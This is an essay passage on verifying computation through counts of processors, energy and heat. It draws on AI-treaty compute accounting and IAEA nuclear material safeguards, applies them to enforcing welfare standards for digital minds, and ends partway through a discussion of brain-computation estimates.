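# Accounting for Energy, Hardware and Heat to Detect Undeclared Computation

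## What inspectors can miss, and why physical accounting is proposed

Physical accounting for computation is a proposed way to check whether the owner of a set of computers has reported everything that runs on them. Computers need processors and electricity, and nearly all the electricity they use ends up as heat. An inspector who counts the processors and measures the energy can therefore estimate the most computation a site could have performed in, say, a month, and compare it with what the owner reported. The approach resembles how nuclear inspectors account for uranium and plutonium. Researchers have developed it mainly for possible treaties on artificial intelligence (AI), under which governments would want to know that no rival was building a powerful AI system in secret.

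The same bookkeeping could support a more speculative kind of agreement. In this scenario, self-governing communities own computers, some of which run artificial or simulated minds. The communities have agreed to a welfare floor, a minimum standard for treating any mind they create, and let an outside verifier inspect what they run. The verifier examines every computation one community has reported (its declared workloads) and finds nothing wrong. But the community also runs minds it never reported and treats them badly, either on the same machines at night or around the clock in a building the verifier doesn't know about. In either case, the inspection report is accurate about the declared workloads but misses the abuse.

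### Why communities might want a welfare floor

The case for a floor depends on the possibility that a computer could host someone who can suffer. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) hold that a system with the right computational structure can be conscious whether it is made of neurons or silicon. They say this tentatively, and philosophers such as John Searle have argued against it. If they are right, an owner could create, imprison, copy or torment a mind inside a machine with no outward sign. They suggest that society may need something like the services that protect children from abuse at home.

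The number of hidden digital minds could be large. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, point out that anyone with enough hardware can copy software exactly and quickly, so a population of digital minds could multiply within a fraction of a human lifetime. They also think such minds could probably run at least thousands of times faster than ours. At a thousand times human speed, a mind would live through almost three years in a day. But Shulman and Bostrom cite an estimate by the economist Robin Hanson that, up to well beyond human speeds, doubling a mind's speed takes close to double the hardware. A year of experience would then take about the same amount of computation whether it passed in a year or an afternoon, which would help anyone trying to detect hidden minds by the computation they use.

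Some digital minds might leave few traces besides their energy use, hardware and heat. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) describes "simulants", minds that live out complex lives inside simulated worlds which people run for entertainment, art or research. Simulants are highly speculative, but they could make up the largest share of digital minds. Unlike a secret AI service, a sealed simulated world could run without customers who might talk about it.

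The case for separate communities, rather than one society with one set of rules, usually starts with Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). The Fraser Institute's *The Essential Robert Nozick* (2023) explains his argument that people and their institutions are so complex that nobody could plausibly design the single ideal society, even if there were one. The most we can reasonably expect, on this view, is a framework that protects everyone's rights and lets people join whichever voluntary association suits them. *The Mechanics of Meta-Utopia* (Ramsahoye, 2026) argues that this has nearly become the consensus view of a good long-term future among researchers in AI alignment and neighbouring circles. It also warns that communities might seal themselves off so well that good and terrible societies persist side by side, with nobody outside able to change the terrible ones.

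Writers in this tradition have looked for the smallest set of common rules that would prevent that. In Scott Alexander's "Archipelago", a thought experiment recounted in *Urgent Coordination Problems Require Narrow Mandates*, a global body may override a community only to make sure that its members can leave. A right of exit helps people who can use it, but does little for a simulated mind that lives entirely on its maker's hardware and may not know that there is an outside. Roko's *The ELYSIUM Proposal* (2024) goes further and adds baseline rules, including a ban on unwanted torture, to a scheme of separate personal utopias. One commenter, Thomas Cederborg, replied that a clever designer could make a mind that eagerly consents to being created and then suffers because of how it is built, which a test for torture would miss because nobody is torturing it. This is a serious objection to any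 simply worded baseline rule, and physical accounting does not answer it. Accounting can help only to check whether the verifier has seen all the computations to which the rules apply.

Bostrom and Shulman think society must be able to govern what happens on any hardware capable of housing minds, including privately owned computers. Monitoring everything on those computers would be risky, because they would also hold their occupants' thoughts and the intellectual property the occupants earn a living from, and stealing a file could amount to kidnapping. Sastry, Heim, Belfield and colleagues (2024) similarly warn in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that poorly scoped monitoring of today's AI workloads could threaten personal privacy and trade secrets. Bostrom and Shulman suggest a digital inspector with full access to a machine, which would report whether a crime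 is taking place and then discard its memories of the visit. This would do much to protect privacy on the machines it inspects, but the inspector would still need to be told which machines exist and whether it has seen everything they do.

### Correctness and completeness

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) bases its scheme on the distinction between correct and complete declarations used by the International Atomic Energy Agency, the United Nations' nuclear inspectorate. A declaration is correct if what it states is true, and complete if it leaves out nothing that the agreement required.

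Inspecting declared workloads, however thoroughly, can show only whether what was declared is correct. Suppose a community runs 1,001 workloads but declares 1,000. Examining 100 of the declared workloads at random gives the verifier evidence about the other 900, and examining all 1,000 with good tests settles whether what was declared is correct. Neither makes the verifier more likely to find the undeclared workload, because it was never on the list.

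One way to improve workload inspection is to build it into the hardware. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that can access all the data and instructions passing in and out. The second processor could confirm claims about the chip's work without revealing the work itself. If the device were trustworthy, it could give the verifier a complete record for that chip. However, Petrie and colleagues expect early versions to compromise on security, and a chip outside such an enclosure would remain as opaque as before.

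### Measuring computation from outside

Bostrom and Shulman note that cryptography may make some things easier to hide in a digital world. But an encrypted workload must still occupy processors, draw current and give off heat. Physical accounting measures all three, which could in principle put an upper bound on the total computation at a site without the verifier reading any of it.

An operation is a single calculation, typically the addition or multiplication of two numbers. Engineers often count floating-point operations (FLOP), which use a standard format for numbers of very different sizes. An accelerator is a processor specialised for doing many operations in parallel. NVIDIA's H100, a widely used accelerator, has a peak rate of very roughly 10^15 operations per second, depending on how many digits of precision the work needs. Real workloads fall short of the peak because chips spend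 time waiting for data. The share of the peak that a workload achieves is called its utilisation.

A joule is a unit of energy, and a watt is one joule per second. An accelerator that draws 700 watts for an hour uses about 2.5 million joules, or 0.7 kilowatt-hours on an electricity bill. The accounting boundary is the physical line around a site at which the verifier counts processors, energy and heat. Its placement matters because a boundary around a whole building also includes the lights, pumps and cooling plant.

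The basic sum is simple. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) gives it in the form that cloud companies would use:

operations = peak rate × utilisation × active seconds × number of accelerators

A count of chips and hours alone leaves the number of operations performed uncertain by a factor of about 90. Baker and colleagues report that utilisation ranges from below 1 per cent to around 90 per cent, depending on the workload, the hardware and the quality of the software. If 1,000 accelerators, each with a peak of 10^15 operations per second, run for 30 days, they perform about 2.3 × 10^24 operations at 90 per cent utilisation and about 2.6 × 10^22 at 1 per cent.

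Energy readings somewhat narrow the estimate of how much computation took place, because a busy chip draws considerably more power than an idle one. However, power does not rise in proportion to the work, so a cautious verifier would assume the highest rate of work consistent with the readings. This gives an operations ceiling, the most computation that the measured hardware could have performed with the measured energy in the period. Subtracting the declared work that the verifier has confirmed leaves the unexplained computation. Some of that remainder will have an innocent explanation, because an honest community with inefficient software performs fewer operations than its machines could have.

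### From a customer's bill to a site's balance

This kind of calculation is called compute accounting, a term that originally had a narrower meaning. Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, used it for estimating how much computation one customer uses on a cloud company's machines. They wanted cloud companies to help governments enforce rules that apply above a certain scale, such as a US requirement at the time to report AI training runs of more than 10^26 operations. The company already knows from its billing records which machines the customer rented and for how long. Multiplying that time by the machines' peak rate and an assumed utilisation gives what they call a theoretical compute budget. Hardware readings, such as counts of executed instructions or the power each machine draws, give an empirical one.

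In that setting the owner of the computers does the accounting and the customer is under suspicion, whereas under a welfare floor the suspicion falls on the owner, who also keeps the records. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, moved the idea towards this harder case. In their version, a data centre records what its chips do, lets a verifier confirm the entries, and then shows that too few chip-hours (one chip-hour is one accelerator running for one hour) remain for a forbidden project. They credited forthcoming work by Baker and colleagues with progress on the argument.

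That work, published in July 2025, redefined compute accounting as estimating the sources of computation and its legitimate uses separately, then checking that the uses account for a high enough fraction of the sources. The older sense is still in use. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* would have cloud companies add up each customer's operations, cross-check the total against the hours they billed, and report to the American export authorities twice a year.

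Baker and colleagues also explain why they would account for computation rather than another ingredient of AI. Algorithms and datasets take up almost no space, so they are easy to conceal. Electricity leaves large physical traces but has countless other uses, and inspectors who tried to account for all of it would end up prying into much of ordinary life. High-end chips are bulky in the quantities that matter and fairly specialised. On this reasoning, the verifier can use energy as evidence of what the chips did without tracing every kilowatt-hour a community consumes.

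### Known machines and unknown machines

Baker and colleagues treat two failures of completeness as separate problems. A community might use declared machines for unreported work, or it might own machines that it never declared. The verifier can draw a boundary around declared machines, install meters and add up the readings. This isn't possible for undeclared machines, so the verifier has to search for them by following chips from the factory or looking for the sites. An undeclared cluster could even be inside a data centre that the verifier already visits.

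A scheme that handles only one of these problems is weak, because a violator will normally choose the route less likely to be detected. If the verifier has a 95 per cent chance of catching unreported use of declared machines but only a 20 per cent chance of finding a hidden site, a violator who knows this will build a hidden site, and the scheme's chance of success will be about 20 per cent. A violator could also do a little unreported work on declared machines and a little elsewhere, so that neither amount stands out. Baker and colleagues suggest allowing a margin for this, such as setting the threshold for each check at half the amount that the whole scheme must catch.

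### From AI treaties to minds

No published proposal seems to apply physical accounting to the treatment of created minds. Bostrom and Shulman come closest, with their call to monitor private hardware and their forgetful inspector, but they don't include a count of processors or energy. Using the method to enforce a welfare floor therefore extends work done for another purpose, and the method fits the new purpose imperfectly in at least two ways.

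Inspectors can miss computation on a small scale. Baker and colleagues set out to oversee thousands of high-end chips running for several months, and they warn that small uses could go undetected within the margins of error of sensors such as power meters. That may be tolerable for a treaty on the most powerful AI systems. But suppose, for illustration, that a human-like mind needs 10^15 operations per second, about the peak rate of one accelerator. At a site with 10,000 accelerators, a 1 per cent error would equal 100 accelerators, or roughly 100 minds. A lower threshold could bring consumer hardware under inspection, since Baker and colleagues calculate that 100 high-end gaming processors match 33 H100s. They left computing on that scale out of their scheme partly to avoid this, but a verifier worried about a few dozen minds could not safely exclude it.

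Confirming declared work raises another problem. A leading method in the AI proposals is to re-run parts of a workload on a trusted computer and compare the results. Bostrom and Shulman hold that running the same program twice produces twice as much experience, other things being equal. If so, a verifier who re-ran part of a miserable simulated life would cause that misery a second time. The verifier would have to confirm such workloads by other means, or re-run only the parts that carry no experience, if anyone could identify them.

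## How nuclear inspectors account for material, and how well it works

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) carried out its first field inspection in 1962 and has more than sixty years' experience of checking records kept by the parties it inspects. Its system of checks, known as safeguards, aims to confirm that states use their uranium and plutonium only for peaceful purposes. According to the IAEA's *Nuclear Material Accounting Handbook* (2008), accounting for nuclear material is the fundamental measure, and seals and cameras complement it.

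*An Overview of Statistical Methods used in Nuclear Safeguards*, by Burr, Bonner and colleagues, compares safeguards to banking, which also combines ledgers with cameras and locked vaults. Nuclear material is harder to account for than banknotes because much of the material in a plant is liquid or powder. The operator has to measure it, and every measurement has some error. The IAEA also has to allow for the possibility that the operator removed material and altered the records to hide the loss.

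### Checking a plant's books

The IAEA uses a plant's design to divide it into material balance areas. The *Safeguards Glossary* (IAEA, 2022) defines these as areas where every transfer in or out and, when necessary, the stock inside can be determined. A state can ask for a separate area around a commercially sensitive step, so that inspectors can measure what enters and leaves without watching the process. Metering a computing site from outside would be similar.

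Within each area, the IAEA picks key measurement points where the material is in a measurable form. These include the inputs, the outputs (including waste) and the stores. The operator measures each batch at these points and records it in a ledger. The operator also keeps records of how the plant ran, which the IAEA checks at some research reactors by measuring the heat that the coolant carries away. The book inventory is the amount of material that should be there, calculated as the last measured stock plus recorded receipts minus recorded removals.

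Typically once a year, the operator takes a physical inventory by listing and measuring everything actually present. IAEA inspectors come at the same time or soon afterwards. They compare the list with the ledger and remeasure a random sample of the items, often with portable radiation detectors. The IAEA calculates the size of the sample with a short formula:

n = N × (1 − β^(1/D))

Here N is the number of items, β is the agency's acceptable chance of missing a theft, and D is the smallest number of items a thief would have to empty to get the amount. Suppose a store holds 100 cans, each with 2 kg of plutonium, and the inspectors want a 90 per cent chance of detecting the theft of 8 kg. A thief would have to empty at least four cans, so the inspectors must measure 44 of the 100. For a 50 per cent chance they would need to measure only 16. The formula assumes that inspectors always recognise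 a tampered can when they measure it. That is reasonable for an empty can but less so for one missing only a little, so the IAEA splits its samples between quick checks for large defects and more precise measurements for small ones.

Inspectors use seals and cameras to monitor material between visits. A seal shows whether anyone has opened a container, and some electronic seals log every opening. Cameras and radiation monitors record movements, and some send their data straight to the IAEA. These tools are meant to maintain what the agency calls continuity of knowledge. If inspectors measured a tank in January and its seal is intact in June, they can rely on the January figure without measuring the tank again.

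### Material unaccounted for

At the end of the period the operator closes the balance:

MUF = opening inventory + receipts − shipments − closing inventory

If a plant starts with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 2,000 kg and ships 1,990 kg, including measured waste, the books show 510 kg. If the physical inventory finds 507 kg, the material unaccounted for (MUF) is 3 kg.

A MUF of 3 kg means different things at different kinds of plant. If the material is in separate items, such as finished fuel assemblies, the MUF should be zero, and any other result indicates a problem, such as a bookkeeping mistake. If the material is liquid or powder, the IAEA expects a nonzero MUF, which can be negative. Some plutonium sticks to pipes and filters, where it is hard to measure, and the operator may recover part of it only when dismantling the plant.

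To judge whether a MUF is suspicious, inspectors need to know how large it could be through measurement error alone. They express this as its standard deviation, σ, a measure of how widely results would scatter if nothing were missing. If the errors in the four terms of the balance are independent, their squares add:

σ²(MUF) = σ²(opening) + σ²(receipts) + σ²(shipments) + σ²(closing)

Random measurement errors shrink relative to the total as measurements accumulate, but systematic errors do not. *Comprehensive Uncertainty Quantification in Nuclear Safeguards* (Bonner, Burr and colleagues, 2017) therefore estimates the two separately. Suppose a plant receives 100 batches of 20 kg and measures each to within 1 per cent, or 0.2 kg. If the errors are random, many of them cancel, and the error in the total is about 2 kg. If they all come from one badly calibrated scale, none cancel. The total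 is then wrong by 20 kg, and more measurements with the same scale would not reduce the 1 per cent error.

The inspectors must also decide how large a MUF should trigger an alarm. When nothing is missing, the measured MUF varies around zero in roughly a bell curve. An alarm set at 1.645σ will go off for 5 per cent of honest balances. Now suppose someone removes an amount L. The measured MUF varies around L instead, with the same spread. For 95 per cent of the results to exceed the alarm level, L has to be another 1.645σ above it:

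L = 1.645σ + 1.645σ ≈ 3.3σ

A loss of 2σ would set off this alarm only about 64 per cent of the time. Cutting the false alarm rate to 1 per cent, which the IAEA gives as typical, raises the smallest loss that inspectors can detect with 95 per cent probability to about 4σ.

Someone has to investigate each false alarm, often by interrupting production. Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman (2014), in *Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?*, warn that frequent false alarms may lead operators to ignore the system or switch it off. But an unexplained MUF leaves theft possible until someone finds the material, which may require a careful clean-out of the plant.

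### How much, and how soon

The IAEA sets its inspection goals in significant quantities. A significant quantity is roughly the amount of material that might be enough to make a nuclear explosive, allowing for losses in manufacture. For plutonium, it is 8 kg. For highly enriched uranium, which is at least 20 per cent uranium-235, it is 25 kg of uranium-235. For uranium at lower enrichment, it is 75 kg of uranium-235, because a weapon-maker would have to enrich it further.

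Critics think these amounts are too large. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* repeats an earlier proposal to cut the figures for plutonium and highly enriched uranium to about an eighth of their current values. That would lower the plutonium figure to about 1 kg and make detection correspondingly harder. Whether a verification system looks adequate therefore depends heavily on the threshold chosen.

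The agency also has to find a loss soon enough for governments to act. To decide how soon, it starts from the conversion time, which is the time needed to turn a material into finished metal parts for a weapon. The IAEA estimates 7 to 10 days for plutonium or highly enriched uranium that is already metal, and one to three weeks for pure compounds such as plutonium dioxide. Material still inside used reactor fuel would take one to three months, and low-enriched uranium three to twelve months. These estimates assume that the factories exist and that the weapon-maker has rehearsed the process.

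According to Kuperman and colleagues, the IAEA's deadline for detecting a diversion of separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium is one month after a sudden diversion, or one year after the start of a gradual one. The IAEA itself estimates that metal and pure compounds can be made into weapon parts in less than a month, so an alarm could meet the deadline and still come after the parts were finished.

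### A large reprocessing plant

Accountancy is hardest at reprocessing plants, which dissolve used reactor fuel and separate out the plutonium. Kuperman and colleagues consider a plant that takes in 800 tonnes of fuel a year and measures it with an uncertainty of 1 per cent. They calculate that the smallest loss accountancy could be expected to detect is 246 kg of plutonium, more than 30 significant quantities.

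If plutonium makes up about 1 per cent of the used fuel, the plant handles about 8 tonnes of plutonium a year. σ for the annual balance is 1 per cent of that, or 80 kg, so 3.3σ is roughly 260 kg, or about 33 significant quantities. The figure of 246 kg corresponds to slightly less plutonium, about 7.5 tonnes a year.

The 1 per cent uncertainty affects the result more. It is the standard deviation the IAEA expects when a plutonium reprocessing plant closes a balance. The IAEA set the value in the 1970s from operating experience and kept it in the 2022 glossary. Some plants may well do better, but if a plant halved its uncertainty, the smallest loss it could reliably detect would still be about 130 kg, or 16 significant quantities. To detect a loss of 8 kg with the same confidence, it would have to measure its yearly flow to within about 0.03 per cent. With the uncertainty at 1 per cent, a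 loss of 8 kg would trigger the alarm about 6 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent when nothing was missing.

According to Kuperman and colleagues, the IAEA's outside advisers recommended a 90 to 95 per cent chance of detecting a diversion, with fewer than 5 per cent false alarms. The agency acknowledged that it could not meet this standard for a single significant quantity and adopted a looser goal based on what its instruments could detect. Kuperman and colleagues object that the agency fitted the standard to the instruments, and add that large MUFs have occurred repeatedly at plants with IAEA-quality safeguards.

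The IAEA's published scores measure how often inspectors completed the checks that the agency required. In 2000, according to the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank in Washington (FDD 2017), the agency fully met its quantity goal at 88 per cent of the 276 facilities holding plutonium or other material directly usable in weapons, and its timeliness goals at 85 per cent. This does not mean that the agency had an 88 per cent chance of catching someone who took 8 kg.

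### What seals and more frequent balances add

The 260 kg figure describes what an annual balance alone would reveal. In practice, anyone removing plutonium would also have to get it past seals and cameras. Some reprocessing plants have seals on tanks of plutonium solution, and some have cameras watching the fuel pool and the route by which fuel enters the process. Seals also reduce the measurement problem, because inspectors can leave a tank out of the calculation if they know nobody has opened it. If a seal breaks, they have to remeasure only that tank, and a 1 per cent error on a tank holding 50 kg is half a kilogram.

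Kuperman and colleagues accept that seals and cameras help but point out that many parts of a reprocessing plant have too many pipes, valves and pumps for them to cover. The IAEA treats a broken seal as a reason to investigate, since the seal may have broken by accident, and relies on remeasuring the material to determine whether any is missing. Where the material is hard to measure, inspectors may be unable to resolve a suspicion raised by a camera.

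Commercial secrecy limits access too. In 2004 Brazil at first kept IAEA inspectors from seeing equipment at its Resende enrichment plant, hiding large areas behind walls and coverings. The two sides reached an agreement later that year. Kuperman and colleagues conclude that even a cooperative country may resist full access, and owners of valuable software would probably do the same.

More frequent balances help because less material passes through the plant in each period. The plant in the example handles about 154 kg of plutonium a week. One per cent of that is 1.5 kg, so a weekly balance could detect a sudden loss of about 5 kg, which is below one significant quantity. In 1990 Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology also showed that weekly inventories could lower the detection threshold for a sudden loss to that level. But Kuperman and colleagues note that a full inventory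 of a large plant takes about a week, so the operator would have to use instruments to estimate the material still in the pipes, and those estimates add further errors.

Weekly balances are less effective against slow losses. If the measurement errors are random from week to week, they partly cancel, and the smallest detectable loss over a year falls from 260 kg to about 36 kg, which is still more than four significant quantities. If the errors come from the same faulty calibration every week, they add up, and the smallest detectable loss remains 260 kg.

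### Iraq and the limits of balanced books

The accounting described so far covers places that a state has declared. Iraq had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, and had placed its declared nuclear material under IAEA safeguards. Inspectors visited regularly and reported no diversion. After the Gulf War in 1991, inspectors with a mandate from the UN Security Council discovered that Iraq had been running a large secret programme to enrich uranium for weapons. The accounts at the declared sites could balance because the secret programme mostly used material and equipment that had never been recorded in those accounts.

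Burr and colleagues link the move to monitoring whole countries to the discovery of an undeclared facility in the early 1990s. More precise measurement would not have exposed that facility, because safeguards at the time concentrated on declared facilities, and routine inspections gave inspectors access only to agreed points within them. The IAEA had the right to request a special inspection elsewhere, but it had to consult the state and get its agreement before going to additional places.

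In 1993 the IAEA began work on checking whether declarations were complete as well as correct. This led in 1997 to the Model Additional Protocol, a template for agreements that individual states can adopt alongside their existing ones. A state with such a protocol reports on more of its nuclear-related activities and gives inspectors "complementary access". Inspectors can go to places on a nuclear site to check for undeclared material, and to other locations to resolve questions about the state's declaration. They can also wipe surfaces with clean cloth and analyse the particles for traces of past nuclear work.

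The IAEA is not allowed to routinely check everything a state reports under the protocol, and it needs its governing board's approval before sampling the air, water and soil of a wide area. If it reviews all its evidence and finds no sign of diversion or undeclared activity, it can draw a "broader conclusion" that all the state's nuclear material remains in peaceful use. It first did so for a state in 1999. This conclusion is a judgement about a whole country, and inspectors cannot confirm it with a calculation like the material balance they use to confirm a single plant's records.

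A broader conclusion also allows the IAEA to reduce some routine checks at declared sites, because a state that diverted plutonium would usually need a secret plant to turn it into weapon parts, and the agency is satisfied that no such plant exists. By 2010, 47 states were under this arrangement. Kuperman and colleagues question this because it requires great confidence that the agency can find every secret facility and that nobody could send the material to another country for processing.

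### Iran since June 2025

The IAEA faces a different problem in Iran, where it lost track of a stock of material it had been monitoring. On 12 June 2025 Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, and inspectors planned to visit the next day. That day Israel began a 12-day bombing campaign, which the United States later joined. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), Iran has not let inspectors return to any of the bombed sites since. In a confidential report of 13 November 2026, the agency told its member states that it did not know the new plant's exact location or whether it contained nuclear material.

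The uncertainty extends to uranium that inspectors had already measured. The agency last estimated Iran's stock of uranium enriched to as much as 60 per cent at 440.9 kg, which would contain about ten significant quantities. EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026) reports that this estimate is for 13 June 2025 and that, as of its report of 1 September 2026, the IAEA could not establish the stock's current size, composition or location. The agency therefore has an opening inventory for the balance equation but cannot measure a closing one, so it cannot calculate a MUF to test.

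Inspectors regained access to other sites for a time. In November 2025 the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, told its board that inspectors had returned to many of the facilities unaffected by the attacks (IAEA, 2025). By 2 March 2026 he was briefing the board on new military strikes (IAEA, 2026). In September, Arete News' *Iran nuclear dispute returns to Security Council on verification gap* (2026) reported that the agency had lost continuity of knowledge over the enriched uranium. Iran replied that normal inspections were "materially impracticable" under continuing attack, according to *Routine nuclear inspections 'impossible' amid aggression* (2026) from Press TV, the Iranian state broadcaster.

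The agency cannot make up for a year without access by calculation. Grossi said in March that the agency believed a significant amount of the most highly enriched uranium was in tunnels at Isfahan, but only an inspection could confirm it. The uranium still exists in some form, so if inspectors regain access, they can weigh and analyse what they find and compare it with the 440.9 kg.

### What carries over to computation

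A verifier who lost access to a computing site for a year would be in a worse position than a nuclear inspector who lost access to a plant. Stolen plutonium leaves the stock short until someone puts the material back, so a later inventory can still reveal the theft. A returning verifier could count the processors, but their past operations would have left no material to measure. A processor that ran an undeclared mind for a year looks much the same as one that ran weather forecasts. The verifier depends on meter readings and logs recorded at the time, so seals on the recording instruments matter even more than they do in a nuclear plant.

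Nuclear methods suit processors well because processors, like fuel assemblies, are separate items, so a count that differs from the records points to a problem rather than to measurement error. Electricity resembles the flow of material through a plant, and the verifier can measure it both entering as current and leaving as heat. Either measurement is hard to convert into operations. A kilogram of plutonium is a fixed amount of material, but the work a processor does in an hour can vary widely with its utilisation. The corresponding test for computation has to allow for that variation as well as for meter errors.

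Nuclear inspectors also have more time to prevent harm than inspectors of computation would. Stolen plutonium harms nobody until someone has made it into a weapon, which takes days or months. It usually has to pass through a second, secret plant as well, where inspectors have another chance of finding it. Undeclared computation can take place on declared machines, and a mind that suffers does so while the program is running. Detection could stop the abuse from continuing, and the prospect of it might deter others, but it would come too late to prevent what that mind had already experienced.

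| Nuclear accounting | Nearest counterpart in computing | How well it carries over |
|---|---|---|
| Material balance area | Accounting boundary around a site | Well, if every power line and cooling outlet crosses it at a meter |
| Stock of separate items, such as fuel assemblies | Stock of processors | Well: the count should match the records exactly |
| Measured receipts and shipments | Electricity in and heat out | Well for energy, but energy alone does not fix the number of operations |
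| Physical inventory at the end of the period | None for operations already performed | Not at all: the verifier needs records made at the time |
| MUF | Unexplained computation | Partly: idle or inefficient machines leave a large remainder even at an honest site |
| Significant quantity | The smallest amount of computation that matters | Partly: the threshold depends on what a mind needs, which nobody knows |
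| Conversion time | None, because the harm happens as the program runs | Poorly: detection can end an abuse but cannot come before it |
| Seals and cameras | Seals on racks and meters, with continuous logs | Well, but nobody can repair a gap by measuring again |
| Swipe samples that reveal past nuclear work | Heat and power use at a suspected site | Poorly: both disappear soon after the machines stop |

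## Choosing the unit of account and the smallest amount that matters

The design of an accounting system starts with the smallest amount it must detect, because that amount determines how accurate every later measurement must be. For example, a community might declare 100,000 accelerators, each with a peak rate of 10^15 operations per second. Each accelerator draws 700 watts alone and about 1 kilowatt including its share of the server's power, so together they draw about 100 megawatts at full load.

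Suppose for now, as before, that a human-like mind needs the full peak rate of one accelerator, so 1 per cent of the site runs 1,000 minds. By the 3.3σ rule from nuclear accounting, a verifier must measure the site's computation to within about 0.3 per cent to detect 1,000 hidden minds, and to within about three parts in a million to detect a single one.

### What to count

The verifier could measure computation in processors, chip-hours, joules, operations or memory. Processors are the easiest to count, but the count doesn't distinguish a chip that sat idle all year from one that ran at full load. It also doesn't distinguish old chips from new ones, unless the verifier converts them into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same total capacity. Chip-hours measure how long chips ran, but not how heavily they were used.

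Joules are easier to measure from outside a building, but the amount of computation per joule depends on the chip. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) lists an older NVIDIA accelerator, the V100, at about 10^14 operations per second and 300 watts, or 3.3 × 10^11 operations per joule. The accelerators in the example perform about 1.4 × 10^12 operations per joule, more than four times as many. A human brain runs on roughly 20 watts, a fiftieth of what one accelerator and its server draw, so chips may still become much more efficient. A limit written in joules would allow more minds each time the community bought better chips.

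Operations come closest to measuring what a program does, whichever chip runs it. Counting them also means the verifier doesn't have to decide what counts as one mind. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* gives the example of a single model on one cluster that holds conversations as a hundred different virtual friends, which could count as one individual or a hundred. However, the verifier has to estimate the number of operations from other measurements.

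Memory is an attractive unit because a mind has to be stored somewhere, however slowly it runs. A human brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, the connections through which brain cells signal. Carlsmith calculates that if each synapse takes one byte to record, a brain would fill the on-chip memory of roughly 3,000 to 30,000 V100s. An H100 has 80 gigabytes, so 100,000 of them could hold only 8 to 80 such minds. *The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 Launched*, a post announcing a survey of the field, lists memory capacity among the main hardware bottlenecks for simulating mammal brains.

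But a verifier could not safely rely on that bottleneck. A community could keep parts of a mind in slower storage outside the accelerators, or recompute them when needed. Carlsmith reports that the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich lacked the 10,000 terabytes he needed to store every connection in a brain simulation, so his program regenerated the brain's anatomy at every step. A mind designed from scratch might also need much less memory than a copy of a brain.

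Operations therefore make the best unit for the books, with chip-hours and joules as evidence of how many took place. A convenient larger unit is the mind-year, the computation needed to run one human-like mind for a year at normal speed:

10^15 operations per second × 3.16 × 10^7 seconds ≈ 3.2 × 10^22 operations

At peak use, a mind-year takes 8,760 chip-hours and about 8,760 kilowatt-hours of electricity. The example site could perform up to 100,000 mind-years of computation a year.

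### How much computation a human brain might need

The figure of 10^15 comes from Carlsmith, who consulted more than 30 experts and tried four methods. He gives most weight to counting the signals between brain cells. Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, sets out the arithmetic. Each neuron fires about 0.1 to 1 times a second, and he allows 1 to 100 operations for the effect of each signal at each synapse:

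(10^14 to 10^15 synapses) × (0.1 to 1 signals per second) × (1 to 100 operations) = 10^13 to 10^17 operations per second

This leaves out processes such as chemicals diffusing through the space between cells. Carlsmith thinks they matter to how the brain works but would add little to the total, because they are slower, rarer or less precisely targeted than ordinary signals. His range also assumes that learning fits within the same budget, which he considers a significant uncertainty.

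Another method estimates the computation needed to imitate one part of the brain and scales it up to the whole. The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that the retina's work takes 10^9 calculations per second. The whole brain is a thousand to a million times larger, depending on whether one compares mass, energy use or number of cells, so his figure scales to between 10^12 and 10^15. Recent neural networks that predict the retina's output use far more computation, and scaling them up gives 10^16 to 10^20. Similar estimates from the visual cortex run from 10^13 to about 3 × 10^17. Carlsmith gives all of these estimates less weight, partly because nobody knows how much of each region's work the artificial systems reproduce.

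The brain's energy supply suggests an upper limit on the computation needed to imitate it. Erasing one bit of information at body temperature releases at least 3 × 10^-21 joules, so a brain running on 20 watts can erase at most 7 × 10^21 bits per second. If one operation is enough to imitate what the brain does each time it erases a bit, 7 × 10^21 operations per second would be enough for the whole brain. Carlsmith finds that assumption plausible but says the result is not a strict physical bound. He also compares how fast brains and computers move information, which suggests anything from under 10^14 to 3 × 10^17 operations per second, but he did not check those figures closely.

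Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 operations per second is enough to perform tasks as well as a human brain, given the right software. He puts the chance that more than 10^21 is needed at under 10 per cent.

Sandberg and Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), a roadmap from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, estimates the computation needed to run a copy of a particular brain at different levels of detail. Simulating groups of neurons would take 10^15 operations per second, and simulating each neuron's firing would take 10^18. Simulating the electrical behaviour of small sections of each neuron would take 10^22, adding the cell's chemistry 10^25, and tracking individual molecules 10^43. These estimates are rough. Carlsmith notes that the roadmap's own method seems to give 10^19 for individual firing, ten times the published figure.

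Carlsmith also reports that Sandberg and Bostrom informally polled attendees at a workshop on brain emulation, and the consensus was that emulation at the necessary level of detail would take between 10^18 and 10^25 FLOP/s. The attendees may not be representative of neuroscientists. A later forecasting model from the Future of Humanity Institute relied on the same consensus and centred its assumptions on detailed electrical simulation.

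Newer work has not settled the matter. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) uses 10^16 as a central value, within a range of 10^15 to 10^17, but only as a reference unit. It does not claim that this much computing would reproduce a human mind. Testing any of these figures would require a working simulation. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) describes a detailed model of 4.2 million neurons from a rat's cortex, while a whole mouse brain has about 70 million. Even when such a model matches recordings from real animals, different settings might match them equally well.

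The choice of estimate greatly changes how many minds the example site could hide:

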